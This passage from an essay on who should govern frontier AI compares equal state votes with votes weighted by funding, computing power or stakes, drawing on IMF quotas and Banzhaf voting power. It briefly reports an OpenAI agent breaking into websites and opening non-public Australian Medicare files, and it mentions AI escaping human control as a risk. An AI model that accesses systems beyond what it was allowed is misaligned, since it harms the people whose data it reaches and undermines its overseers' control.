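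Goodin concluded that everyone whom any available option might affect should be included in the decision. He saw that this would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything, and he thought such a worldwide electorate impractical. As a substitute, he proposed that a community that cannot include outsiders should limit what it may do to them or compensate them afterwards. Mottley's demands in Bridgetown for compensation and a power to cut off models closely resemble this second-best solution, and neither requires a vote.

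Frontier AI fits the principle better than most technologies do. Australia is not a frontier state, yet on the day of the Security Council meeting its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. A software agent can reach any connected country within seconds, so a safety decision could affect almost everyone.

Being affected by a decision does not always give someone a claim to vote on it, though. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman choosing among four suitors. Her choice greatly affects all four, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it, because the choice is hers. Frontier states could make the same argument about their own companies and data centres.

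The reply is that the suitors lose only something they hoped for, whereas the Barbadian depositors lose their own money. Nozick's example shows that the principle should cover decisions that might wrong people or seriously endanger them, but not those that merely disappoint them. Under this narrower principle, Barbados has a strong claim to a say in whether a dangerous model goes on sale, and a much weaker claim to a say in how cheaply the United States sells its chips.

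### Counting people instead of states

The all-affected principle applies to people, which is the most serious difficulty in using it to defend an equal vote for states. Tuvalu has fewer than 10,000 inhabitants and India has about 1.46 billion. If each state has one vote, a Tuvaluan has roughly 150,000 times the voting weight of an Indian.

If all 193 UN members vote, a simple majority takes 97 votes and a two-thirds majority takes 129. Ranking the members by their projected 2025 populations in the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* and counting up from the smallest to each threshold gives the least populous coalition that could win.

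| If all 193 members vote | Smallest states needed | Their combined population | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| To carry a simple majority | 97 | about 283 million | 3.4% |
| To carry a two-thirds majority | 129 | about 719 million | 8.7% |
| To block a two-thirds majority | 65 | about 78 million | 0.9% |

The 97 smallest states together have fewer people than the United States, which has one vote. Requiring a two-thirds majority raises the smallest winning coalition, but only to under a tenth of humanity, and it lets states with less than 1% of the world's people block everyone else. Abstentions lower the number of votes needed, as in the Second Committee, where 79 votes were enough.

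These are extreme cases that are unlikely to occur. The 97 smallest states include Israel, Libya, Norway, Belarus, Singapore and Kuwait, which rarely agree. The Group of 77, through which developing countries coordinate at the UN, is a much more plausible majority. It has more than 130 members, enough for a two-thirds majority if they all agree, and even without China they contain about three-fifths of the world's people. When a resolution passes because most of the Global South supports it, its supporters usually represent most of humanity.

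Defenders of equal votes can also argue that a state is more than a collection of individuals. A country can suffer as a whole, such as when an attack disables its only port or its central bank, and its people share a government that has to deal with the result. If votes followed population, Barbados would have about 0.003% of them and almost no influence on decisions. Some federations address this problem by giving their units equal weight in one chamber, as the US Senate does for Wyoming and California. But the United States also has a House of Representatives, whose seats follow population. The comparison therefore supports giving states some equal weight, but not using equal votes as the only count.

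Those who most strongly object that equal votes for states treat people unequally rarely want votes by population, which would give India 18%, China 17% and the United States 4%. Their objection gives no reason to prefer votes by money or computing power, which are even further from one person, one vote. African governments can argue from both the number of states and the number of people. Lamola reminded the Assembly that Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people and more than a quarter of the UN's members (Paulsen, in *International Relations and Cooperation Minister Calls for UN Reform*). Equal votes would give Africa more than its share of population, but votes by population would still give it far more than votes by number of data centres.

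### Rules that states cannot contest

Wagner's complaint about standards that arrive ready-made does not depend on whether the standards are good. Philip Pettit, a philosopher who revived the republican idea of liberty, explained in *Republicanism* (1997) why such a complaint can matter. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit calls this domination, which people escape when those with power over them must answer to their objections.

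No treaty binds a government that has not accepted it, so a supporter of control by frontier states can reply that international law already protects every state. That protection is much weaker in markets. In his message to the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said that acceptance of the Paris principles should be a condition for access to markets, according to allAfrica (2026). By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the principles. If the signatory countries carried out this idea, a Nigerian company could not sell its model there without meeting standards that Nigeria had no part in writing.

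Barbados has had to satisfy standards set by a body it does not belong to. The Financial Action Task Force, which has about 40 members and sets standards against money laundering, kept Barbados on a public list of countries under increased monitoring from 2020 to 2024. Banks tend to treat business with listed countries as riskier. Barbados is a member only of a regional partner body of the Task Force.

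It is harder to say whose freedom a vote would protect. The rules apply to citizens, but governments cast the votes, and some governments do not allow their people to contest anything. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed 59 of 195 countries as "Not Free" in its 2025 report. Buchanan and Keohane similarly argued that it is unclear how a government that violates its citizens' rights could make an institution legitimate by consenting to it on their behalf. This problem already arises with AI, since the resolution that the Second Committee approved in November came from Russia, which Freedom House classes as "Not Free".

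Weighted votes would still give power to undemocratic governments. China would be one of the two largest holders of votes by computing power, and a rich monarchy could buy a larger share than a poor democracy. Limiting the vote to democracies would solve this problem but exclude China, and without China a safety rule for frontier AI would cover only part of the frontier.

Taking away a dictatorship's vote also does little for its subjects, who would then have no representative abroad or at home. How badly a government misrepresents them depends on the issue. An authoritarian government has the same reasons as its people to fear an AI agent that shuts down the power grid, and it will probably vote accordingly. But its interests differ sharply from theirs on the use of AI for surveillance, censorship or policing. The objection to giving such governments an equal vote is therefore weak for rules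 on dangers from abroad, but strong for rules on what a government may do with AI at home, because unaccountable rulers would help decide what they themselves are allowed to do.

The UN has occasionally excluded a government without expelling its state. In 1974 the General Assembly barred apartheid South Africa's delegation from taking part, although the country remained a member. Governments seldom agree to use this remedy, perhaps because many would prefer not to have their own credentials examined.

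People can also contest decisions without going through their governments. Since 1993 the World Bank's Inspection Panel has accepted complaints directly from people who say a Bank project has harmed them. An AI body could adopt a similar process, which would give people living under dictatorships a voice that their government's vote cannot. But the Panel only judges whether the Bank followed its own policies. People who think the policies themselves are wrong still need someone who can vote on them.

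### Standards that are hard to undo

Many governments also want a say now because they may not be able to get one later. The clearest precedent is the Security Council. Amending the UN Charter requires two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Council, and states have enlarged the Council only once, when they agreed in 1963 to go from 11 seats to 15 with no new permanent seats. The Charter's authors expected a general review, and the General Assembly decided in 1955 that a review conference should take place at an appropriate time, but it has never been held. Lamola is still asking for permanent African seats, and he says that 70% of the Council's resolutions over the past decade concerned conflicts in Africa.

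Early AI rules could become fixed in a similar way, since companies build their testing around the first definitions and thresholds, and inspectors train on them. Some rules also lock in the ranking of states. Suppose governments capped the computing power of training runs at a level that American and Chinese companies had already exceeded. Those companies would keep the models they had, while countries trying to catch up could not legally train with as much computing power. The cap might be necessary for safety and still have this effect, which is why Dar can support slowing frontier AI in principle but distrust whoever designs the slowdown. A vote at the founding would let latecomers insist on conditions, such as shared access to the most capable models, before the cap took effect.

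A founding vote, however, is worth little to a government that cannot tell which clause of a technical draft will matter. Many ministries have no one who could judge whether a threshold is set at the right level, so their delegates may follow their regional group or whichever large state helps them most. There is some evidence that large states pay for influence. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it held one of the Council's rotating seats. This may be a sign that poor states' votes are for sale. It also shows that a vote benefits even a government without expertise, which would otherwise have nothing to bargain with.

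States have found ways to share expertise. Since 2001 an advisory centre in Geneva has given developing countries free or subsidised legal help with WTO matters. In the climate talks, small island states pooled their negotiators, worked with outside lawyers and scientists, and successfully pressed for the 2015 Paris Agreement to mention a 1.5°C warming limit. In both cases these countries had a say in the forum, which gave them and their donors a reason to pay for advisers. There would be little reason to help a country gain expertise if it had to be expert before it could vote.

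Regulators also need more than the knowledge of how to train a frontier model, as the weakness of models in African languages and Caribbean creoles shows. If voting required detailed knowledge of frontier systems, most rich governments would fail to qualify too, because companies hold nearly all of that knowledge. Guterres warned in Bridgetown that power is passing from states to a small number of companies and people, and allocating votes by expertise would speed that up.

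Equal votes are still poorly suited to questions that require expertise. Delegates can sensibly vote on how much risk their people should bear, who pays for harm, and who gets access to the technology, since these are questions about interests. But whether a particular test detects a particular danger is a technical question, and a majority of governments is no better placed to answer it than a majority of shareholders.

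## The argument for control by those who bear the costs and risks

If a majority of governments judges technical questions poorly, an obvious alternative is to leave decisions on frontier AI to the states that build it. Supporters tend to make five claims together: those who pay should have control; frontier states will not join a body that can outvote them; only these states have the expertise and legal power to enforce rules; they give up most when development is limited; and they carry the risk. These claims need separate tests, because someone can accept that the United States will refuse to be outvoted and still deny that it has a right to more votes than Barbados.

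### What the United States asks for

The United States would gain more than anyone from votes by computing power, but its government has not asked for them. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told a UN debate that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to Axios (2025). That year the US government also told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that attempts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive" and that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. Kratsios repeated the position in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), arguing that governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people.

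Washington objects to international authority over AI, so its objection covers a body with weighted votes even if Washington held most of them. The objection rests on sovereignty, which is also the starting point for supporters of an equal vote. The American version is close to Marshall's principle in *The Antelope* that no nation may impose its rule on another. In practice, this leaves each frontier state in charge of its own companies and the other 191 UN members with nothing to vote on.

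Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told a summit in June that the measure of sovereignty in the AI age is the ability "to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He called this "innovation sovereignty" and was arguing against countries that try to build every part of the technology at home. Taken literally, though, his definition would make a state's sovereignty depend on its contribution. That departs further from Vattel than weighted voting does, since a state with few votes in the IMF is still fully sovereign.

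The US government also plays down the dangers of AI, which makes it hard to argue that the US should have control because Americans bear the greatest risk. Kratsios called existential risk (human extinction or something comparably bad) an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Trump dismissed AI risks as a "hoax" in September 2026, The Straits Times reported. In November he was more cautious, telling Asian and Pacific leaders that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

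China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and Xi has called for early warning and emergency response systems. Like the BRICS statement, this gives little indication of which voting rule China would accept. Explicit arguments for votes by contribution come mostly from people designing hypothetical institutions. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), for example, proposes a jointly owned AI project with a US voting majority.

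### Paying for AI

The claim about payment is based on a principle from company law, that those who fund a shared undertaking should control it in proportion to their contributions. The IMF and the development banks apply this principle. Proponents conclude that because frontier states fund frontier AI, they should control decisions about it.

The second premise is shaky, because companies and their investors pay for most frontier AI, and many of those investors are foreign. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, including Alphabet and Microsoft. If payment earned control, Norway would have a claim through its shares, while the US government would have to base its claim on subsidies and public research. That would be reasonable, but Congo could then make a similar claim based on the cobalt it supplies.

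The first premise holds only for what the money buys. Someone who pays for a chemical plant may decide what it makes and what it charges, but paying for it does not entitle them to write the safety rules for the town next to it, even though those rules affect the plant's profits. Similarly, a company that pays for a training run has a good claim to decide what the model is for, but a poor claim to decide how much danger other people should live with.

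Defenders of control by payers can fall back on the more modest argument that contributors will stop contributing if others decide how to spend their money. That is often true, as the American debt to the UN shows. But a prediction that contributors will do this doesn't give them a right to do it. The same is true of the claim about joining.

### Refusing to be outvoted

A limit on frontier training achieves little unless the United States and China comply. If neither will join a body that can outvote it, an effective body must give them control. Forethought defends its proposed US majority on these grounds of feasibility, and admits that its small founding group would be "unjust to most of the world's population".

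There is good evidence that the United States dislikes being outvoted, including its refusal to join the Seabed Authority. Still, it has sometimes accepted much less than control. In 1997 it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections on members' territory and is run by a council on which the United States has one vote among 41. Congress then passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The United States wanted protection against decisions it could not accept, and it got that without the power to decide for other members.

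The argument about joining supports giving frontier states a way to block rules that would bind them, such as a veto, a blocking minority or a right to opt out. It does not support giving them enough votes to pass rules over the objections of others, because a state that fears being outvoted does not need that power to protect itself.

The need to include both states also counts against contribution-weighted voting if votes follow computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. With votes in those proportions, the United States could pass any measure alone, even one that required a two-thirds majority, and China could block nothing. China would then have the same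 reason to stay out that the United States has under equal votes. An institution that needs both states as members therefore needs a rule under which neither can outvote the other.

Other governments may still decide to give a frontier state more control than it deserves, because a safety rule that excluded it would protect nobody. The extra control would be a concession in exchange for its cooperation rather than a right, so it would make sense for them to keep the concession small and open to renegotiation.

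### Expertise and the power to enforce

Supporters of control by frontier states also argue that rules work only if the people who write them understand the technology and someone can enforce them. The frontier states have the experts, as well as the companies and data centres that the rules would have to cover. Helberg came close to this argument in June, when he described a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing America's most advanced models, meant to keep friends and partners from being attacked, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). On this account, the United States already looks after other countries' safety.

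In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey defend unequal votes but reject extra votes for experts. They argue that an expert can tell better than others whether a measure will achieve its goal, but has no special insight into what other people want and no particular inclination to pursue it. They think experts should have influence by persuading those who vote. They allow an exception where everyone has the same interests and people differ only in what they know. A question such as whether a test can detect a model's ability to design a pathogen comes close to that, but the exception favours a panel of scientists over a government with more votes.

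The point about legal power is stronger. Only the US government can order an American company to stop a training run, and no foreign inspector can enter a data centre in Texas without American permission. But a government may not use the power it has. Tanner and colleagues describe a US executive order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and which expressly rules out mandatory licensing or prior approval. A country that leaves safety rules to the US because the US can enforce them therefore depends on a government that has chosen, for now, not to compel developers.

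Some enforcement power also lies outside the United States and China, so allocating votes on that basis would give them to a wider group. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of those chips, and the European Union can close a very large market to a product. States do not need to control a rule to enforce it well. EU members regularly apply laws on which they were outvoted, because they expect other members to do the same when outvoted.

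### Losing most from limits

Limits on frontier AI hurt the countries that would otherwise have developed it. Trump warns that international regulation could hold the United States back in its race with China. The fair-minded version of this complaint is that a majority with little to lose should not be able to impose a heavy loss on a minority, so those who would lose most should have the most say over limits.

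This is a strong argument. A hundred governments without an AI industry might vote to cap training runs because the cap would narrow the gap between their companies and American ones. They would lose little from the cap, and it would not make them any safer.

Not every loss gives the loser a claim to control. When a city bans dumping waste in a river, the factory that dumped there pays more than anyone else, but few people would give it most of the votes on the ban, because it is losing the chance to shift its costs onto people downstream. If a limit on frontier AI stops companies from exposing others to serious danger without their agreement, the companies' lost profit is the same kind of loss. How much a frontier state's loss should count therefore depends on the purpose of the limit.

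States outside the frontier would lose too. The IMF estimated in July 2026 that AI could, under the right conditions, raise sub-Saharan Africa's economic output by about 4% over ten years, according to The Straits Times. A cap that delayed such gains would cost Africans a sum that is small by American standards but would matter more to them.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, which gives the complaints about loss and risk a general principle. The principle comes from the same concern as the all-affected principle, but it also specifies how much power each affected person should have. They define a person's stake as the difference the decision makes to that person's interests, meaning how well their life goes and not money alone. Feeling strongly about an issue does not increase a person's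 stake.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey use the principle to explain familiar practices. Citizens have equal votes in national elections because their stakes are roughly equal. A village decides on its own playground because outsiders have almost nothing at stake. An individual decides alone what to believe. In each case, they argue, giving everyone equal power would show people less respect, since those who hardly care about the outcome could overrule those whose lives it greatly affects.

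They also prove that voting can select the option that is best overall if each vote is weighted by how much the voter has at stake. Suppose people choose between options *x* and *y*, and write *I*(*x*) for how well a person's interests fare under *x*. Each person's vote has the weight |*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|, where *f* is a function that counts a given gain for more when it goes to someone badly off. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, *x* wins exactly when its supporters' gains, measured by *f*, exceed its opponents' losses. The winner is then the option with the higher total of *f*(*I*), which is the measure of what is best overall.

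The choice of *f* can reverse the result of a vote. In one example, a rich country and two poor ones, all with equal populations, vote on whether to allow a new model. Allowing it would raise the average person's interests in the rich country from 100 to 121 and lower them in each poor country from 16 to 9. If *f* gives no priority to the badly off, the rich country's weight is 21 and each poor country's is 7, so the model is allowed by 21 to 14. If *f* is the square root, the rich country's weight is 11 − 10 = 1 and each poor country's is 4 − 3 = 1, so the model is rejected by two to one.

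Votes by stakes can therefore give very different results from votes by money, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey say it is possible to give the worst-off any desired degree of priority. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby say that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's measure of stakes is open to serious objections, and that a vote's weight should depend only on how far the decision affects the voter's interests. By that standard, too, a state's chips or contributions would matter only through their effect on people's lives.

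If governments voted on their citizens' behalf, each government's vote would be weighted by its population times its citizens' average stake. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so it would hold a majority alone only if the average American's stake were about 23 times that of the average person elsewhere. The United States and China together would hold a majority only if their citizens' average stake were about 3.7 times that of everyone else. Such ratios are quite plausible for a decision on taxing American data centres, but much less plausible for a decision on whether to risk a global disaster.

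Two further parts of the theory are awkward for frontier states. Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply their principle to formal votes combined with influence gained by illegitimate means, such as threats and bribes. So a state that already sways decisions by threatening to wreck the rules should, strictly, get fewer formal votes, although they concede that nobody could adjust votes so finely. They also think the principle "cries out for" some kind of world government, because so many decisions now have worldwide consequences.

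### Who bears the risk of a catastrophe

At the end of the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, its chair, the Bangladeshi foreign minister Khalilur Rahman, said that many speakers had asked who bears the risks of AI and who is accountable when harm occurs. Supporters of control by frontier states argue that the people of those states are the most exposed to the dangers of frontier AI, and that those most exposed to a danger should have the most say over it.

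The second premise has some support. Data centres attract spies and saboteurs, and Forethought lists strikes on data centres among the threats other countries might make if the United States tried to build very advanced AI alone. American workers may lose their jobs first, because American firms adopt new models early. If a company or government used AI to seize power, the first victims would probably be citizens of its own country.

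The catastrophes that worry researchers most would reach beyond the country where they began. An engineered virus would spread by air travel, and it would probably kill a larger share of people where there are few hospitals. Attacks on banks or power grids would do the most lasting damage in low-income countries, which have very few teams to respond. An AI system that escaped human control would have no reason to stay in one country. If a disaster killed the same fraction of people everywhere, almost four-fifths of the dead would be people who lived outside the United States and China.

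In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed a break-in that shows, on a small scale, how easily the effects of AI cross borders. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company's agents broke into several websites, including this portal, and other laboratories later reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News. OpenAI is an American company, and Australians had no say in how it tested or supervised the agent.

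The Medicare case undermines the idea that the risks of frontier AI fall mainly on the country that develops it or on countries that have chosen to buy it. But it is weak evidence about catastrophes, since opening files is a small harm compared with a pandemic. One incident also cannot show that Australians face more danger than Americans, who are just as reachable.

The claims about loss and risk also weaken each other. Frontier states would lose from a limit and might suffer without one, and supporters of their control tend to count both as reasons for more votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure a stake by the difference between the options, so the two partly cancel out. Suppose that releasing a model would bring each American a gain of 10 and each Barbadian a gain of 1, while the risk of disaster gives each of them an expected loss of 8. Release would leave each American better off by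 2 and each Barbadian worse off by 7, so each Barbadian's stake is three and a half times as large as each American's.

With a much smaller risk, the result reverses. If the expected cost of disaster is 0.5 and the Barbadian's gain is only 0.2, the American's stake is 9.5 and the Barbadian's is 0.3, a ratio of more than 30 to 1. If everyone outside the United States were in the Barbadian's position, the United States would deserve a majority of the votes on its own. So the principle favours frontier states when the danger is slight and they keep most of the benefits, but it favours everyone else when the danger is grave, which is the situation a body for preventing catastrophes is meant to address.

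The dispute then depends on an empirical question, how large the risk is, and the parties disagree about the answer. A government that regards the danger as a hoax will conclude that its own citizens have nearly all the stakes, while Barbados will conclude the opposite. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that they don't offer a ready-made method. An AI body that tried to set votes by stakes would first need someone to estimate the risk, and the choice of who does so could determine in advance how votes are divided.

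### Bearing a risk and creating one

"Frontier states carry the risk" can mean that their people might be hurt, or that their companies run the dangerous activity. A driver who speeds through a village carries risk in both senses, because he might injure himself or a pedestrian. The danger to himself gives him an interest in the speed limit, as it does everyone on the road. The danger he creates for others gives him duties towards them, and is no reason to let him set the limit.

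International law treats dangerous activities in roughly this way. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington state. It ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, generalised the duty in draft articles of 2001. A state where a hazardous activity takes place should try to prevent significant harm abroad, and should notify and consult the countries likely to be affected. If they cannot agree, the state of origin still decides, but it has to take the others' interests into account.

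On this model Australia would be owed precautions, a prompt warning and perhaps compensation, but no vote on what OpenAI may build. There is also a precedent from 1978, when a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, broke up and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars under a 1972 convention that makes states liable for damage their space objects cause on the ground. The Soviet Union paid three million, and nobody suggested that Canada should also have a vote on Soviet launches.

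But the existing rules fit AI badly. The 2001 articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences", so an agent that reads files on a foreign server is at best a borderline case. New duties for AI would require a new agreement, which would itself have to be voted on.

Duties also lose much of their value as the harm grows. A government can investigate a break-in, close the security gap and seek compensation. After a catastrophe there may be no court to hear the claim, and no sum would make up for millions of deaths. The duty that matters in such cases is to take enough precautions beforehand. If only the state that profits from the activity decides how much is enough, it judges its own case, so the people at risk have reason to want a part in the decision, whether through a vote, an independent inspectorate or a court. The argument from risk, which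 supporters of control by frontier states often treat as their strongest, therefore supports giving outsiders a say on the gravest dangers.

### Pax Silica

Frontier states can get much of what weighted votes would give them by choosing their partners and setting the terms of supply. The United States does this through Pax Silica, a coalition it leads to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the American technology think tank ITIF.

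The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no voting rule, creates no decision-making body and imposes no binding duties, using verbs such as "encourage", "intend" and "endeavor" instead. Its signatories want to cooperate on enforcing their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technology, so each government keeps its own policies. They also promise to try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology, but the text does not define a trusted partner or explain who decides which partners qualify. Since American companies hold most of that technology, the US government can largely make that decision itself.

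In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which supports "pro-innovation" regulation and joint exports. It also does not specify how the signatories would settle a disagreement. In November ten members resolved in the San Francisco Declaration to set up working groups. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed groups, on subjects including policy frameworks, supply chains and the security of AI.

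Money gives the United States further influence. Tanner and colleagues report that in July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a system in Panama's ports to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. The United States provides the funds and decides who receives them, so its control here doesn't depend on votes.

Opinions differ on how much power the Pax Silica coalition has. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers in India called it a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Bean defends the coalition in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in November that the lack of global governance of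 AI poses an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Not all members share Washington's hostility to international institutions. Two of them, Singapore and Kazakhstan, also signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal.

Australia was one of the seven founders. The declaration it signed mentions cooperation to protect critical infrastructure from "undue access", but it does not require members to warn each other when an AI agent from one of their companies has broken into a government system.

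## How weighted votes turn into control

The United States has about a sixth of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, yet the other 190 members cannot amend the Fund's treaty or change any member's contribution without it. A member's control over a body with weighted votes depends on its share of the votes, the threshold for a decision, how the other members split the remaining votes, and what counts as a contribution. A body that allotted votes on frontier AI by money or computing power would face the same questions, which the IMF has dealt with since 1944.

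### Where the IMF's votes come from

Each IMF member has a *quota*, the sum it commits to the Fund, and the quota determines most of its votes. Since 2008 a formula has guided the size of quotas:

calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is the member's share of a world total. GDP is a weighted average, 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at rates that adjust for price differences. Openness is the sum of a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows swing, since a country with volatile income may need to borrow more. Reserves are its holdings of gold and foreign currency. The exponent slightly favours small economies. It raises a share of 20% by about 8% and a share of 0.02% by about 53%, before the IMF rescales the results to add up to 100%.

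Governments treat the result of the IMF's quota formula as a starting point and bargain from the quotas they already have, so a country's actual share can be far below its share under the formula. China holds about 6.4% of quotas, and the formula would give it roughly twice that.

Every IMF member also receives the same number of *basic votes*. In 1944 the founders set the number at 250 per member, on top of one vote for each $100,000 of quota. Basic votes made up about 11% of the total in 1945, and more in the 1950s as new countries joined. Members then raised quotas repeatedly without raising the number of basic votes, which fell to only about 2% of the total by the mid-2000s. In 2008 members agreed to triple basic votes and fix their combined share at about 5.5%, so that further quota increases would not dilute them. The reform took effect in 2011.

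Basic votes make up much of the smallest members' voting power but have very little effect on outcomes. They account for about three-fifths of Barbados's votes, but Barbados still has only about 0.05% of the total. Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* reports that 17 African countries, including Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo, share one seat on the Executive Board and 1.40% of the votes. With one vote per IMF member, these countries would hold almost 9%.

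### A veto with a sixth of the votes

The United States holds 17.42% of IMF quotas but 16.49% of votes, because basic votes dilute its share. Ordinary decisions, such as approving a loan, need a simple majority. Forethought lists higher thresholds of 70% for investment decisions and 85% for quota changes and treaty amendments. Even if all 190 other members agreed on an amendment, their 83.51% of the votes would fall 1.49 points short.

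No other state can block an amendment alone, since Japan and China, the next largest members, have about 6% of the votes each. But the members of the European Union can do it together, with about a quarter of the votes. The five original BRICS countries have roughly 14%, which is just too little, but the enlarged bloc has enough.

Amending the treaty originally required 80% of the votes, which gave the United States a veto as long as it held more than 20%. As its share approached that level in the 1970s, members raised the requirement to 85%, so the United States could accept a smaller share without losing its veto. An analysis of a proposed AI body based only on vote shares would miss a change like this.

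A member with a veto can block decisions but cannot pass them alone. To approve a loan, the United States needs allies with about another third of the votes, which it can usually find among Europe, Japan and Canada. The Executive Board rarely takes formal votes, and a member with a veto can get its way without using it.

### Reform that needs the veto holder's consent

The 85% rule lets the United States block any proposal to reduce its own power. In 2010 IMF members agreed to double quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to under-represented countries. The reform could not take effect without US approval, which Congress did not give until December 2015.

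IMF members review quotas regularly, but the next attempt to redistribute them failed. The United States "unilaterally blocked" quota reform in the fifteenth review, which ended in 2020, according to *IMFC Chair's statement analysis Annual Meetings 2023* (2023) by the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank. A realignment would have raised China's share and reduced those of the United States and Europe.

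In December 2023 IMF members concluded the sixteenth quota review with a 50% quota increase for every member. This proportional increase would give no member more votes relative to another, and the United States would keep its veto, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out. Even this increase has stalled. By 29 October 2025, 132 members had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*, but the United States had still not ratified it in April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026). That month the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase within the year, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). In May the Executive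 Board gave members another six months to consent, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

Redistributing quota shares is now a matter for the IMF's seventeenth quota review. The IMF's *Chair's Statement* (2025) reports that the ministers who steer the fund agreed in April 2025 that changes in shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy while protecting the voice of the poorest. It also acknowledges that consensus will require "progress in stages". A year later the ministers' committee, the IMFC, endorsed guiding principles for the talks.

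The United States has a particular reason to be cautious about the formula, which would give it about 15% of quotas and, once basic votes are added, slightly less than 15% of the votes. If members applied the formula in full, the United States would lose its veto unless they also raised the threshold again. This helps to explain why the formula has so little effect on actual quotas, even though all members accept it as a guide.

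In an AI body, vote shares could become outdated much faster, because computing power moves between countries more quickly than GDP does. Suppose governments set the votes by computing power in 2027 and required 85% of the vote to change them. Any state that started with more than 15% could block any change and keep its share after its lead had disappeared. The rule for revising votes would matter as much as the first allocation.

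### Vote share and voting power

In *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965), the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure how much control a share of votes gives. A member is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. A member's *Banzhaf index* is the number of winning coalitions in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

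Suppose members A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 of 100 votes, and a decision needs 51. Three coalitions can win:

- A and B have 99 votes, and both are decisive.
- A and C have 51 votes, and both are decisive.
- A, B and C have all 100 votes, and only A is decisive, because A can win with either of the others.

A is decisive three times, B once and C once, so their Banzhaf indices are 60%, 20% and 20%. B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power, because each can win only with A.

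Changing the threshold changes the members' power, even if each keeps the same number of votes. If a decision needs 67 votes, A and B must agree and C is irrelevant, so the indices become 50%, 50% and 0%. If it needs all 100 votes, each member has a third of the power. If a single vote moves from B to A, A has 51 votes and can decide every simple-majority vote alone, so the other two have no power.

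In 1964 the six members of the board that governed Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and needed 58 to pass a measure. Any two of the three largest members could pass a measure together, but one of them plus the three smallest had at most 56 votes. The member with 21 votes therefore held 18% of the total but could never affect a result. In a weighted AI body, a middle power could likewise pay for a fifth of the votes and have no influence over decisions.

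Banzhaf's method treats every coalition as equally likely, although allies tend to vote together and rivals rarely do. It measures only the power that the voting rules give a member, not the influence of its diplomats. The index also combines the ability to pass measures with the ability to block them. When the threshold is very high, few coalitions win and nearly every member is decisive in them, so large and small members get almost the same score. An index for the IMF's 85% decisions therefore understates how much more easily the United States can block a reform than Barbados can.

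### What to count

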